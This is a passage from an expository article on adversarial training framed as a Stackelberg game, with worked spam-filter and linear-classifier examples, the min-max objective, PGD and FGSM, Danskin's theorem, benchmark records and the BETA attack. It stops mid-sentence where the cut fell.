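# Adversarial training as a Stackelberg game between model and attacker

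## Leaders, followers and classifiers under attack

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, developers alter inputs to fool the current version of the model, then train it on the altered inputs. They do this to prepare the model for people who will try to fool it the same way once it is in use, such as spammers who reword a message until it gets past the filter, or fraudsters who learn which purchases trigger an alarm and avoid them.

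Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, typically models this situation as a Stackelberg game. One player, the leader, commits to an action, and another, the follower, observes it before acting. The defender leads by training and deploying the model, and the attacker follows by altering inputs so that the model errs. The attacker can therefore base every choice on the finished model, and a defender who ignores this is likely to build a model that looks better than it is.

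### What training takes for granted

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for instance mail into spam and legitimate mail. It describes each input by a set of features (for mail, typically which words occur in it), combines the features by means of adjustable numbers called parameters, and outputs a class. Training is the search for good parameters. The developers collect examples whose right class they know, and they pick a loss function, which puts a number on how bad each output is. The crudest loss function charges 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer. A training algorithm then looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over the n examples as small as possible:

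minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σ loss( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ its right class, and f(xᵢ; θ) the class that the classifier outputs when its parameters are θ.

A low loss on old examples, such as mail that people have already sorted, is useful only because it predicts a low loss on new ones. That prediction rests on the assumption that the new inputs come from the same probability distribution as the old. Developers usually check a model on examples that they kept out of training. This can show that the model has merely memorised its training set, but it cannot show that the assumption is false, because the held-out examples come from the same old collection.

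Data can change for many reasons that don't involve an attacker, and methods exist for models that must keep up with slow drift. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that these methods are not enough against an attacker, because they let the data change over time but not as a function of the classifier. Early spam filters, for example, did well until spammers began to add innocent words to their messages and break up the telltale ones with stray punctuation. When the filters caught up with those tricks, the spammers found others.

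Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separate poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training process or its data, from evasion, in which the attacker alters inputs to a trained model. Evasion is the case that fits a defender who leads and an attacker who follows, because a poisoning attacker acts before there is a finished model to observe.

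### Saying who the attacker is

Calling a model robust means little without specifying the attacker. A threat model defines what the attacker may change, what it knows and what it wants.

Without a limit on what the attacker may change, the problem has no solution, because a spammer free to change everything could send a perfect copy of a legitimate message. In practice the copy would sell nothing, so he has no reason to send it. Dalvi and colleagues model this as a cost for every alteration, so the spammer leaves a message alone when disguising it would cost more than its delivery is worth to him.

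Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the model's answers to its queries. Gray-box attacks cover the range in between, such as when an attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. They call black-box attacks the most practical and acknowledge that the white-box assumption is very strong, but they study white-box attacks because these test a system against the worst case. In game terms, these settings differ in how much of the leader's move the follower observes.

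### A filter with one parameter

A spam filter with one parameter is enough to show how the game works. Suppose a program gives every message a score, and the filter blocks messages that score above a threshold, which is the parameter. The old mail contains three legitimate messages, with scores 1, 2 and 3, and three spam messages, with scores 6, 7 and 8. In the threat model, the spammer knows the threshold, wants his mail delivered, and can lower the score of any of his messages by up to 3 points.

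A threshold of 4.5 lies in the middle of the gap and separates the old mail perfectly. But once the filter is running, the spammer lowers the message at 6 to 3 and the message at 7 to 4, and both get through. The message at 8 can't go below 5, so the filter still blocks it.

An action that serves a player best, given what the other player has done, is a best response. The defender can work out the spammer's best response to any threshold before choosing one, and the results for four candidates look like this:

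| Threshold | Errors on the old mail | Errors after the spammer's best response |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 (legitimate message blocked) | 1 (legitimate message blocked) |
| 3.5 | 0 | 1 (spam delivered) |
| 4.5 | 0 | 2 (spam delivered) |
| 5.5 | 0 | 3 (spam delivered) |

With the threshold at 3.5, the only error is letting through the spam message that started at 6. No threshold makes fewer errors, because the spammer can lower that message's score to 3, the same score as a legitimate message. A threshold of 2.5 also makes one error, but it blocks the legitimate message, which is usually worse for mail. Dalvi and colleagues weighted that error 10, 100 or 1,000 times as heavily as letting a spam message through, and 3.5 is the better threshold under any of those weights.

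The middle column of the table shows what an ordinary test measures, and 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 all score perfectly on it. Robust accuracy, which can be calculated from the right-hand column, is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attacker's best permitted change. It is five in six at 3.5, four in six at 4.5 and three in six at 5.5.

Working from the last move back to the first in this way is called backward induction. The defender, who is the leader, finds the best response of the attacker, who is the follower, to each possible choice of parameters, then picks the parameters that give the lowest loss. If a*(θ) is the attacker's best response to parameters θ, and L(θ, a) is the defender's loss when the attacker does a, the defender minimises L(θ, a*(θ)), whereas ordinary training minimises L(θ, no change). The defender's problem contains the attacker's optimisation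 problem as a constraint, which makes it a bilevel problem. One can solve it by hand with four thresholds and three spam messages, but with millions of parameters even the attacker's problem is hard.

### Payoffs, equilibrium and chance

If delivered spam were all that mattered, the defender would lose exactly what the spammer gained from each message that got through, making the game zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's best response is also the worst one for the defender, so the defender's problem is to minimise its maximum loss, which is the form that robust training uses.

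Every other game is general-sum, including the filter game once its payoffs are more realistic. Blocking a legitimate message hurts the defender without helping the spammer, and altering a message reduces the spammer's payoff. Suppose a delivered message adds 2 to his payoff and each point he takes off its score subtracts 1. Against a threshold of 3.5, he would have to take 2.5 points off the message at 6. That would subtract more than delivery adds, so he leaves the message alone, and the same filter now makes no errors. The defender therefore needs to know what the attacker wants as well as what he can do.

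The definition of a solution depends on the order of moves. Suppose the defender and spammer choose at the same time, and alterations are free again. The usual solution is then a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. A threshold of 3.5 and a spammer who takes 3 points off every message form an equilibrium. The spammer cannot get more than one message past that threshold, and no threshold makes fewer than one error on his altered mail. A threshold of 4.5 with the same spammer is not an equilibrium, because the defender, facing spam at 3, 4 and 5, would do better by switching to 3.5.

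The Nash equilibrium and the leader's solution agree in this example, but in other games they differ, and moving first then either helps or hurts the leader.

Both players in the example use a pure strategy, which is a single action. A mixed strategy is a random choice among actions with fixed probabilities. For example, a filter might choose between thresholds of 2.5 and 3.5 with equal probability for each message. A spammer who knew those probabilities would still not know which threshold the filter would use on his next message.

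### Where the idea comes from

The leader-follower model comes from the study of firms. Heinrich von Stackelberg (2011), in *Market Structure and Equilibrium*, the English translation of a German book of 1934, analysed markets between free competition and monopoly. In what is now called the Stackelberg model, two firms sell the same good, and the price falls as their total output rises. The leader predicts how the follower will respond to each quantity it could produce, then chooses the most profitable one. The follower sees that quantity and chooses its own. Game theorists later generalised this reasoning as subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan must be a best response from every point of the game onward. The economist Eric Maskin credits von Stackelberg's model with anticipating that concept by many years.

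The Stackelberg model of firms depends on two conditions that also apply to classifiers. The follower must observe the leader's action, and the leader must be unable to reverse it. The second condition matters because the leader would want to reduce its quantity once the follower has chosen, and it earns its extra profit only because it cannot. A deployed classifier is a commitment for as long as the defender does not change it, which may be years for a classifier built into a camera chip and hours for a mail filter.

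Planning for the worst case has a separate source in statistics. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) treated statistical inference as a zero-sum game between the experimenter and Nature. Nature picks the true probability distribution, the experimenter picks a rule for drawing conclusions from data, and neither knows the other's choice. A minimax rule minimizes the largest possible expected loss. Wald had outlined the theory in 1939 and saw its connection with game theory in 1945. He admitted that Nature has no wish to hurt anyone, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it had. That assumption is at least partly true of a spammer, who does choose the data and whose interests conflict with the defender's, even if they are not exact opposites.

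Dalvi and colleagues brought the game to machine learning. They studied naive Bayes, then the standard method for filtering spam, which closely resembles the one-parameter filter above. Each word in a message raises or lowers a score according to how much more or less often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and the filter blocks the message when the score passes a threshold. The threshold depends on the penalties for the two kinds of error. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message, the filter blocks a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5 to 1.

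They defined a Nash equilibrium for their game but did not compute one, because the number of possible strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features and because an equilibrium assumes an opponent who plays optimally, which they thought highly unrealistic. Instead, they followed a chain of responses. The defender first builds a filter as if nobody would tamper with the mail. The spammer then finds the lowest-cost set of changes that gets each message past this filter, and the defender builds a new filter to counter those changes. For each incoming message, the new filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into it. A harmless-looking message therefore becomes suspect if it is the lowest-cost disguise for a good deal of likely spam.

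The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, and let the spammer add up to 20 words to each spam message. At the penalty of 10, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages and all 481 after the spammer added words. On the same altered mail, the new filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the gap was smaller, with the ordinary filter missing 408 and the new one 164.

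The collapse from 94 to 481 is the more robust half of this result, because it requires only a fixed filter and a spammer who knows it, though Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. The recovery to 93 requires much more: the defender has to know the spammer's costs and plan, and the spammer has to keep responding to the original filter after it has been replaced. The new filter's formula gives a spam message zero probability of being spam if its sender could easily have disguised it but did not. A spammer who stopped disguising his mail would therefore have got the messages that the original filter caught past the new one. A Stackelberg game allows for this change of strategy, because the follower responds to the filter that the defender actually deploys. A 2011 spam-filtering game makes this response part of the training problem.

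## How min-max robust training works

The easiest game to build into training is the zero-sum one, because the defender only needs to know what the attacker can do. Researchers developed this approach mainly on neural networks that classify images. These networks are built from layers of simple calculations, often with millions of parameters. The attacker changes the colour values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a network that classified the original correctly misclassifies the altered copy.

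### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's problem as

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S: L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct class, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. The attacker adds to x a perturbation δ from the set S that the threat model permits. E is the expected value over the input distribution, which training replaces with the average over its examples. For images, S usually contains every perturbation that changes each colour value by at most ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

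Training typically uses cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. This loss is near 0 when the model is confident and correct, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. A loss that only counted errors would be useless here because it stays constant until the predicted class changes, so it can't be used to find which small change would help.

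The maximum is inside the minimum because the attacker moves after the defender. The game is zero-sum because the attacker tries to maximise the same loss L that the defender tries to minimise. The attacker can choose a separate δ for each input, so maximising the loss on every input also maximises the average loss.

If the defender could bring the worst-case loss close to zero, almost no input would have a permitted change that fools the model, however the attacker searched for one. Mądry and colleagues saw this as the main advantage over earlier defences, which targeted particular known attacks. The guarantee covers only the changes in S and depends on finding the true maximum loss.

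Gao, Liu and Yu (2022) proved in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* that this game has a Stackelberg equilibrium and that the leader's strategy in it is the solution of adversarial training. Their theorem assumes a network of fixed width and depth, built from ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise), with every parameter confined to a bounded range. It also assumes that the loss is continuous and that the follower finds an exact best response among all changes of size up to ε. The proof uses the fact that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set attains its maximum and minimum. A worst change therefore exists for every combination of input and parameter setting, and some parameter setting has the lowest worst-case loss.

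If a solution exists, it follows almost directly from the definitions that it is the equilibrium. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the solution, and its "best" network is the one with the lowest worst-case loss, which may not be the one with the highest robust accuracy. Gao and colleagues also claim that the two coincide when the loss measures the margin by which the correct class wins or loses. Their proof assumes that the network with the lowest average loss makes the fewest errors, which is not always true. For example, if one network has margin losses of −10 and +1 on two images, where a positive loss is an error, and another has −1 on both, the first has the lower average loss but makes one more error.

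### One training step

Adversarial training approaches the solution by repeating one step many times. The program draws a batch of labelled images and runs an attack on each of them against the current model. This training attacker stands in for the real one. The standard choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within the permitted range and then repeats

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y) ) )

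The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each colour value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. PGD moves every colour value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and "clip" cuts any total change larger than ε back to ε. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven repetitions with α = 2 and ε = 8. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used 40 repetitions with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1.

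The attack uses only the sign of the gradient because the limit applies to each colour value separately. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) explains that the loss rises fastest under such a limit when every value moves by the full step size α, even if its effect on the loss is small. The paper adds that the raw gradient at an unaltered image is typically too small for efficient progress.

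The program then updates the parameters as in ordinary training, except that it uses the altered images:

θ ← θ − η · (average over the batch of ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y))

The learning rate η sets the size of the update. Because the update changes the model, the program discards the altered images and runs a new attack on the next batch. An image gets a new random starting point each time it is reused, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running several attacks on it within one training step.

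Most of the extra work goes into the attack, because each repetition needs another gradient. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the cost of a training step with a ten-repetition attack at nine times that of an ordinary step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a cheaper and older approximation that takes one full-sized step:

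x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) )

The FGSM perturbation would be the attacker's exact best response if the loss were a linear function of the input. For a small ε, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations. For a larger ε, the loss is less linear, and a model trained only on FGSM can fail completely against PGD. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100 with N-FGSM, a one-step method that adds random noise. At the smallest ε tested, robust accuracy was 22.7% with N-FGSM and 23.8% with PGD. At the largest ε, it was 0% with N-FGSM and 4.1% with PGD.

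### A case with an exact answer

A formula gives the attacker's best response to a linear classifier, so no search is needed. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and outputs class +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. For an input x with true label y and a weight vector w, the margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right.

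If the attacker may move each feature by up to ε, moving feature i by δᵢ changes the margin by y·wᵢ·δᵢ. The most he can subtract through that feature is ε|wᵢ|, by moving it the full distance against the sign of y·wᵢ. The features don't interact, so he does this with all of them, and the worst-case margin is

y(w·x + b) − ε · Σ|wᵢ|

A linear classifier with w = (2, −1) and b = 0 gives the input x = (1, 0.5), with label y = +1, a margin of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The absolute weights add up to 3, so an attacker who can change each coordinate by up to ε can reduce the margin by 3ε. With ε = 0.3, the attacker moves the input to (0.7, 0.8), and the margin falls to 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6. With ε = 0.6, the attacker moves it to (0.4, 1.1), and the margin falls to 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3, so the classifier is wrong. The output flips when ε passes 0.5, because 3ε then exceeds the original margin.

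FGSM finds exactly these worst-case inputs because the loss rises in the same direction everywhere. The min-max problem also becomes ordinary minimisation, since the defender can put the formula for the worst-case margin directly into the training loss.

The formula also shows why imperceptible changes are dangerous. Their effects add up across all the features, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so many tiny changes can together outweigh a large margin.

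The same example also shows why robustness may reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. For x = (1, 0.5), a classifier with weights (2, 1) has a margin of 2.5 on the unaltered input, while one with weights (2, 0), which ignores the second feature, has a margin of 2. At ε = 0.6, however, their worst-case margins are 2.5 − 1.8 = 0.7 and 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. The second feature is real evidence, but each unit of weight on it adds 0.5 to the margin and lets the attacker subtract 0.6. A defender who minimises the worst-case loss on such inputs therefore ignores the feature, even though it would help on inputs that nobody attacks.

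### Why the update can ignore the attacker's reaction

The parameter update treats the altered images as fixed data, although the attacker would choose different changes against a different model. Let δ*(θ) be his best response and φ(θ) = L(θ, δ*(θ)) the worst-case loss on one example. By the chain rule of calculus,

dφ/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂δ) · (dδ*/dθ)

Training computes only ∂L/∂θ, the direct effect of the parameters. The product that it leaves out is the effect of the attacker's reaction.

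Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967, gives conditions under which nothing is lost. Suppose that S is closed and bounded, and that L has a gradient with respect to θ that varies continuously with both θ and δ. If exactly one change δ* attains the maximum, then φ is differentiable at θ and

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, δ*)

The model's gradient needs no term for the attacker's reaction because the attacker's perturbation δ* already maximizes the loss over the allowed set S. If δ* lies inside S, the loss is flat there in every direction. If δ* lies on the edge, the loss may still rise outwards, but the attacker cannot leave S. A slight shift in the attacker's best response therefore has a negligible effect on the loss.

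The linear example confirms this. At ε = 0.3, the worst-case margin is 2x₁ − x₂ minus 0.3 times the sum of the absolute weights. Its derivative is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 with respect to w₁ and 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 with respect to w₂. These are the coordinates of the altered input (0.7, 0.8), and holding that input fixed and differentiating its margin gives the same values.

The argument works only because the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. If the attacker has a different objective, as a spammer might, ∂L/∂δ is generally not zero at the attacker's best response, so the defender has to work out how the attacker will react to changes in the model.

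Even in the zero-sum game, neural networks meet the theorem's conditions only roughly. Mądry and colleagues derived from it that a small step against the gradient at any loss-maximising change to the input lowers the worst-case loss, but this can fail when several changes tie for the maximum. Suppose two changes tie, and the gradients of the loss with respect to two parameters are (1, 3) under the first and (1, −3) under the second. A step in the direction −(1, 3) lowers the loss under the first change but raises it under the second, at a rate of 8 per unit of step size, so the attacker switches to the second change and the worst-case loss rises. A step in the direction (−1, 0) lowers the loss under both.

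ReLU units also create kinks where the loss has no gradient, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land on one. A more serious gap is that PGD finds a good change but is not guaranteed to find the best one. Maini and colleagues accept that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply, and justify the method by its results. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that an attack that falls well short of the maximum can mislead the parameter update. They also note that PGD's results depend on its step size and number of repetitions, and that people usually stop it early.

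### The evidence from 2017

To test whether PGD gets near the maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On any one image, the runs ended at nearly the same loss, with no outliers, but the endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the permitted range. This suggested that the attacker's problem has many local maxima with nearly equal loss, and that any of them would do for training.

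Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that a network robust to PGD would be robust to every attack that relies on gradients. The restarts only partly support the conjecture. All 100,000 runs used the same procedure, so they would all have missed a higher peak that PGD tends not to find, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that such isolated peaks could exist. Many peaks of equal height also make near-ties common, and Danskin's theorem gives the least assurance in those cases. Drawing a new random start each time an image comes up probably helps, because successive updates then train the network against different peaks.

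The experiments also found that robust classification takes a larger network. An ordinary classifier has to separate points, whereas a robust one has to separate the whole box of permitted changes around each point, which can require a much more intricate boundary. On MNIST, the smallest networks learned nothing useful from PGD training and put every image in the same class, although they could learn the task from unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a standard network with one whose layers were ten times as wide. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly:

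| Network and training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, ordinary training | 92.7 | 27.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Standard width, PGD training | 79.4 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| Ten times as wide, ordinary training | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Ten times as wide, PGD training | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

PGD training raised accuracy against the 20-step attack from almost nothing to about 45%. The extra width added only 2 points, but it cut the accuracy lost on unaltered images from 13 points to 8.

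On MNIST the results were much better. An ordinary network correctly classified 99.2% of unaltered digits, but only 6.4% after an FGSM attack. The PGD-trained network correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered digits and 89.3% after the strongest attack in the test, which ran 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. After a single 40-step run, it classified 93.2% correctly.

On both datasets, accuracy fell as the attack got stronger. Robust accuracy is defined as accuracy against the attacker's best permitted change, which any given attack may fail to find. Every measured figure is therefore an upper bound, and the 46% and 89% from 2017 were the lowest anyone had found for those networks at the time.

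### Records since then, and what they cost

Researchers now compare robust image classifiers mostly on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models. The best CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 75.28% of images under attack at ε = 8/255 and 93.6% of unaltered images. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best model reaches 62.12% under attack, with ε half as large, and 78.80% on unaltered images. Both models date from 2024, as do the newest entries on the leaderboard. The CIFAR-10 record rose by about 30 points in the seven years to 2024 and has not improved since.

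Much of the gain in robustness came from more data and larger networks. A network can fit the attacks on its training examples without becoming robust on new examples. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this in a network trained on ten-step PGD. The network's robust accuracy on test images jumped when the learning rate first dropped, after 100 passes through the data, then declined as training continued.

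CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers used generative models to produce more images like them. Earlier work had used up to 50 million synthetic images and reached about 71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% with 300 million synthetic images, a larger network, and a better balance between network size and data. The current record holder uses the same architecture and adds a modification made after training.

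These last few points took a lot of computation. Training the 74% model required more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though the task has only ten classes and thumbnail-sized pictures. Testing also takes a lot of computation, so *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) measures robust accuracy on only a quarter of the test images.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated from the results. They estimated that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited resources. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then used for AI. The compute estimate is fragile because it extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude. If it is a thousand times too high, the run would take about three years, and if it is a million times too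 high, about a day.

The ceiling on robust accuracy comes partly from the threat model. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that AutoAttack had produced against their best network, and estimated that people would also score only about 90%. The attack had changed the rest so much that the original label no longer fitted. Limiting the change in each colour value to 8 is meant to keep the altered picture in its class, but when it fails to do so, the objective penalises the defender for a correct answer.

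The loss of accuracy on unaltered images is harder to see, because papers on robust models rarely report what a model would achieve without adversarial training. Bunzel made this comparison and found that the record-holding robust model is 5.9 points less accurate than the best standard classifier on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 points less accurate on ImageNet. Part of this gap comes from differences in architecture. Compared with standard models of the same or a similar architecture, robust models were on average 7.6 points worse on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points worse on ImageNet. The ImageNet average is more reliable, because every robust model there was compared with a standard model of the same architecture, while more than half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons used a related one.

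Some of the ordinary accuracy lost in adversarial training may be recoverable. Gao and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and trained it further on unaltered images, letting its parameters change by no more than 3%. Its ordinary accuracy rose from 72.2% to 75.4%, and its robust accuracy stayed at 40.1%. But they measured this on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, most of which must have come from the training set, so the gain may be smaller on new images.

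Whether robust training is worth the loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs depends on how often attacks occur. The min-max objective leaves out this frequency because it treats every input as attacked. Suppose that a standard CIFAR-10 classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered images and no attacked ones right, while the record-holding robust model gets 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of attacked ones right. If all errors are equally bad, the robust model is better only when more than about 7% of inputs are attacked. This threshold would be lower if errors caused by attacks did more harm than ordinary ones, as they may in fraud detection.

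## When the attacker used in training is too weak or has the wrong goal

The min-max guarantee covers every permitted change to an input, but training only uses the changes the training attacker finds. If worse changes exist, the defender has committed to a model trained against the wrong attacker.

### A defence against a single step

In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 using the one-step FGSM as the attacker. They then tested it against attacks with ε = 8. At the end of training, the network correctly classified 94.22% of images altered by FGSM but only 1.62% of images altered by 40-step PGD. A checkpoint from the same run, chosen for its accuracy on held-out images, reached 42.66% under the same PGD attack, so the network had gained some robustness and then lost it as training continued.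 Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

The final network classified only 75.43% of unaltered images correctly, so altering the images with FGSM raised its accuracy by 19 points. This can happen because FGSM computes its step from the model's own gradient and the correct label, so the model's parameters determine how the attacker changes the image. Training can therefore lower the loss either by making the model robust or by distorting the loss surface so that the gradient produces a harmless change. The change can even reveal the correct class to the model, an effect known as label leakage.

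Suppose the loss on an image is 0.1 with no perturbation, rises to 3 halfway to the perturbation limit, and falls back to 0.1 at the limit. FGSM goes straight to the limit and finds a loss of 0.1, whereas PGD takes smaller steps and can stop near the peak. A defender who trains only on FGSM has no reason to flatten the peak, because no training image lands on it. The resulting model is good against a follower who always takes one full step, but real attackers aren't restricted to that.

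PGD training has a milder problem called robust overfitting, the decline in robust accuracy after the first learning rate drop that the previous section described. With ten-step PGD as the training attacker, accuracy against the 40-step attack was 45.91% at the best checkpoint and 39.45% at the last. Accuracy against FGSM also fell, from 51.98% to 47.39%, so, unlike in catastrophic overfitting, the model had not just learned to defeat one attack. The usual remedy is to stop early and keep the best checkpoint.

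### An attacker that maximises the wrong quantity

Robey and colleagues trace robust overfitting to the attacker's goal. An attacker wants the model to make an error, but PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, a smooth stand-in for error. A change to the input can produce a high loss without causing an error.

They illustrate this with two possible outputs of a classifier with K classes. With ten classes, the first output might give the correct class a probability of 11%, one wrong class 9% and the other eight 10% each. The second gives the correct class 49% and one wrong class 51%. The first output is right but has a cross-entropy loss of −ln 0.11 = 2.21, while the second is wrong but has a loss of only −ln 0.49 = 0.71. An attacker who can produce either output and maximises this loss will choose the first and miss the error.

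The mismatch grows with the number of classes, K. A model is certainly right if it gives the correct class more than half the probability, which corresponds to a loss below ln 2 (0.69). It is certainly wrong if the correct class gets less than 1/K, because some other class must then have more. This corresponds to a loss above ln K, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. Between these limits, the model can be right or wrong at the same loss. With two classes, as in a filter that separates spam from legitimate mail, the limits coincide, so an attacker that truly maximises cross-entropy finds an error whenever one exists.

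The two outputs are hypothetical, but Robey and colleagues also give a case in which an exact maximiser fails. A linear classifier has two features and gives its three classes the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input (0, −1) belongs to the first class and gets the scores 1, 0 and 0. The attacker may move it a distance of up to 0.8 in any direction:

| Attacker's goal | Altered input | Scores | Cross-entropy | Result |
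|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cross-entropy | (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | Correct |
| Best score for one wrong class relative to the correct one | (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | Error |

The cross-entropy attacker brings both wrong classes close to the correct one, although he only needs one of them to overtake it.

### Separate objectives for the two players

The original objective is to minimise the model's error rate after the attacker has maximised it. The error rate gives neither player a useful gradient, so both need a substitute objective.

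The defender can minimize any smooth loss that is never smaller than the error count, because lowering this upper bound also limits the number of errors. Cross-entropy with base-2 logarithms is such a bound. If the model is wrong, the correct class has at most half the probability, so the loss is at least 1. Maximizing the same loss is unsound for the attacker, because raising an upper bound does not necessarily raise the error count.

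What the attacker needs is a quantity whose sign shows whether the model is wrong. If fⱼ is the model's score for class j and y is the correct class, the negative margin for a wrong class j is

Mⱼ(θ, x + δ) = fⱼ(x + δ; θ) − f_y(x + δ; θ)

It is positive when class j beats the correct class. For each wrong class, the attacker finds the permitted change that makes Mⱼ largest, then keeps the best of these changes. If its negative margin is positive, he has caused an error. If it is negative, no permitted change can cause one. Maximising the negative margin therefore solves the attacker's original problem, and it gives him a gradient to follow. The result is a bilevel problem:

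minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(θ, x + δ*, y) ]

subject to: δ* maximises, over δ in S, the largest Mⱼ(θ, x + δ) among the wrong classes j

The two players now optimise different functions, so the game is general-sum in form, although the attacker still tries to cause the same errors that the model is trained to avoid. Robey and colleagues call the attack BETA, for "best targeted attack".

BETA's guarantee, like PGD's, assumes that the attacker finds a true maximum. Like PGD training, BETA training also holds the altered image fixed while updating the parameters. Danskin's theorem no longer justifies this shortcut when the model and attacker have different objectives, so BETA training solves its bilevel problem only approximately.

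In the experiments, it stopped robust overfitting. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly. The last two columns give the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks. MART is a variant of PGD training that gives more weight to misclassified images.

| Training attacker | Unaltered images, best checkpoint | Lowest under attack, best checkpoint | Lowest under attack, last checkpoint |
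|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 82.0 | 40.3 | 0.0 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 | 43.6 | 39.5 |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8 | 44.8 | 41.1 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

A defender who stops training early gains little robustness from BETA. At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA was less than a percentage point more robust than PGD training and slightly less robust than MART, though it was more accurate than either on unaltered images. 20-step BETA was the most robust, but the other methods were trained against ten-step attacks.

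BETA also needs much more computation, because it searches for a change towards every wrong class. This takes nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and would take 999 on ImageNet. Robey and colleagues take the results as a sign that the wrong surrogate causes robust overfitting. But their comparison changes both the attacker's goal and the amount of searching, and it doesn't include a PGD attacker with nine starts per image, which would help separate the two effects. It also covers only one type of network on one dataset.

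When used to test models, BETA came close to AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses. On nine robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, accuracy under BETA was 0.03 to 0.17 points higher than under AutoAttack. BETA ran about five times as fast, using 30 steps from one start, while AutoAttack used 100 steps and five restarts. However, one of AutoAttack's components, which also targets particular wrong classes, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine models with the same 30 steps. The result is good evidence for targeting wrong classes one at a time, which evaluators were already doing.

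### Steps that raise the worst-case loss

Even if the attacker has the right goal and finds a true maximum, the defender can still update the model in the wrong direction. This can happen when the attacker has more than one best response, although Mądry and colleagues had concluded from Danskin's theorem that it could not. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the loss rises at any learning rate.

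The theorem actually gives the rate at which the worst-case loss φ changes when the parameters move in a direction d:

rate of change of φ = max over all best responses δ* of d · ∇_θ L(θ, δ*)

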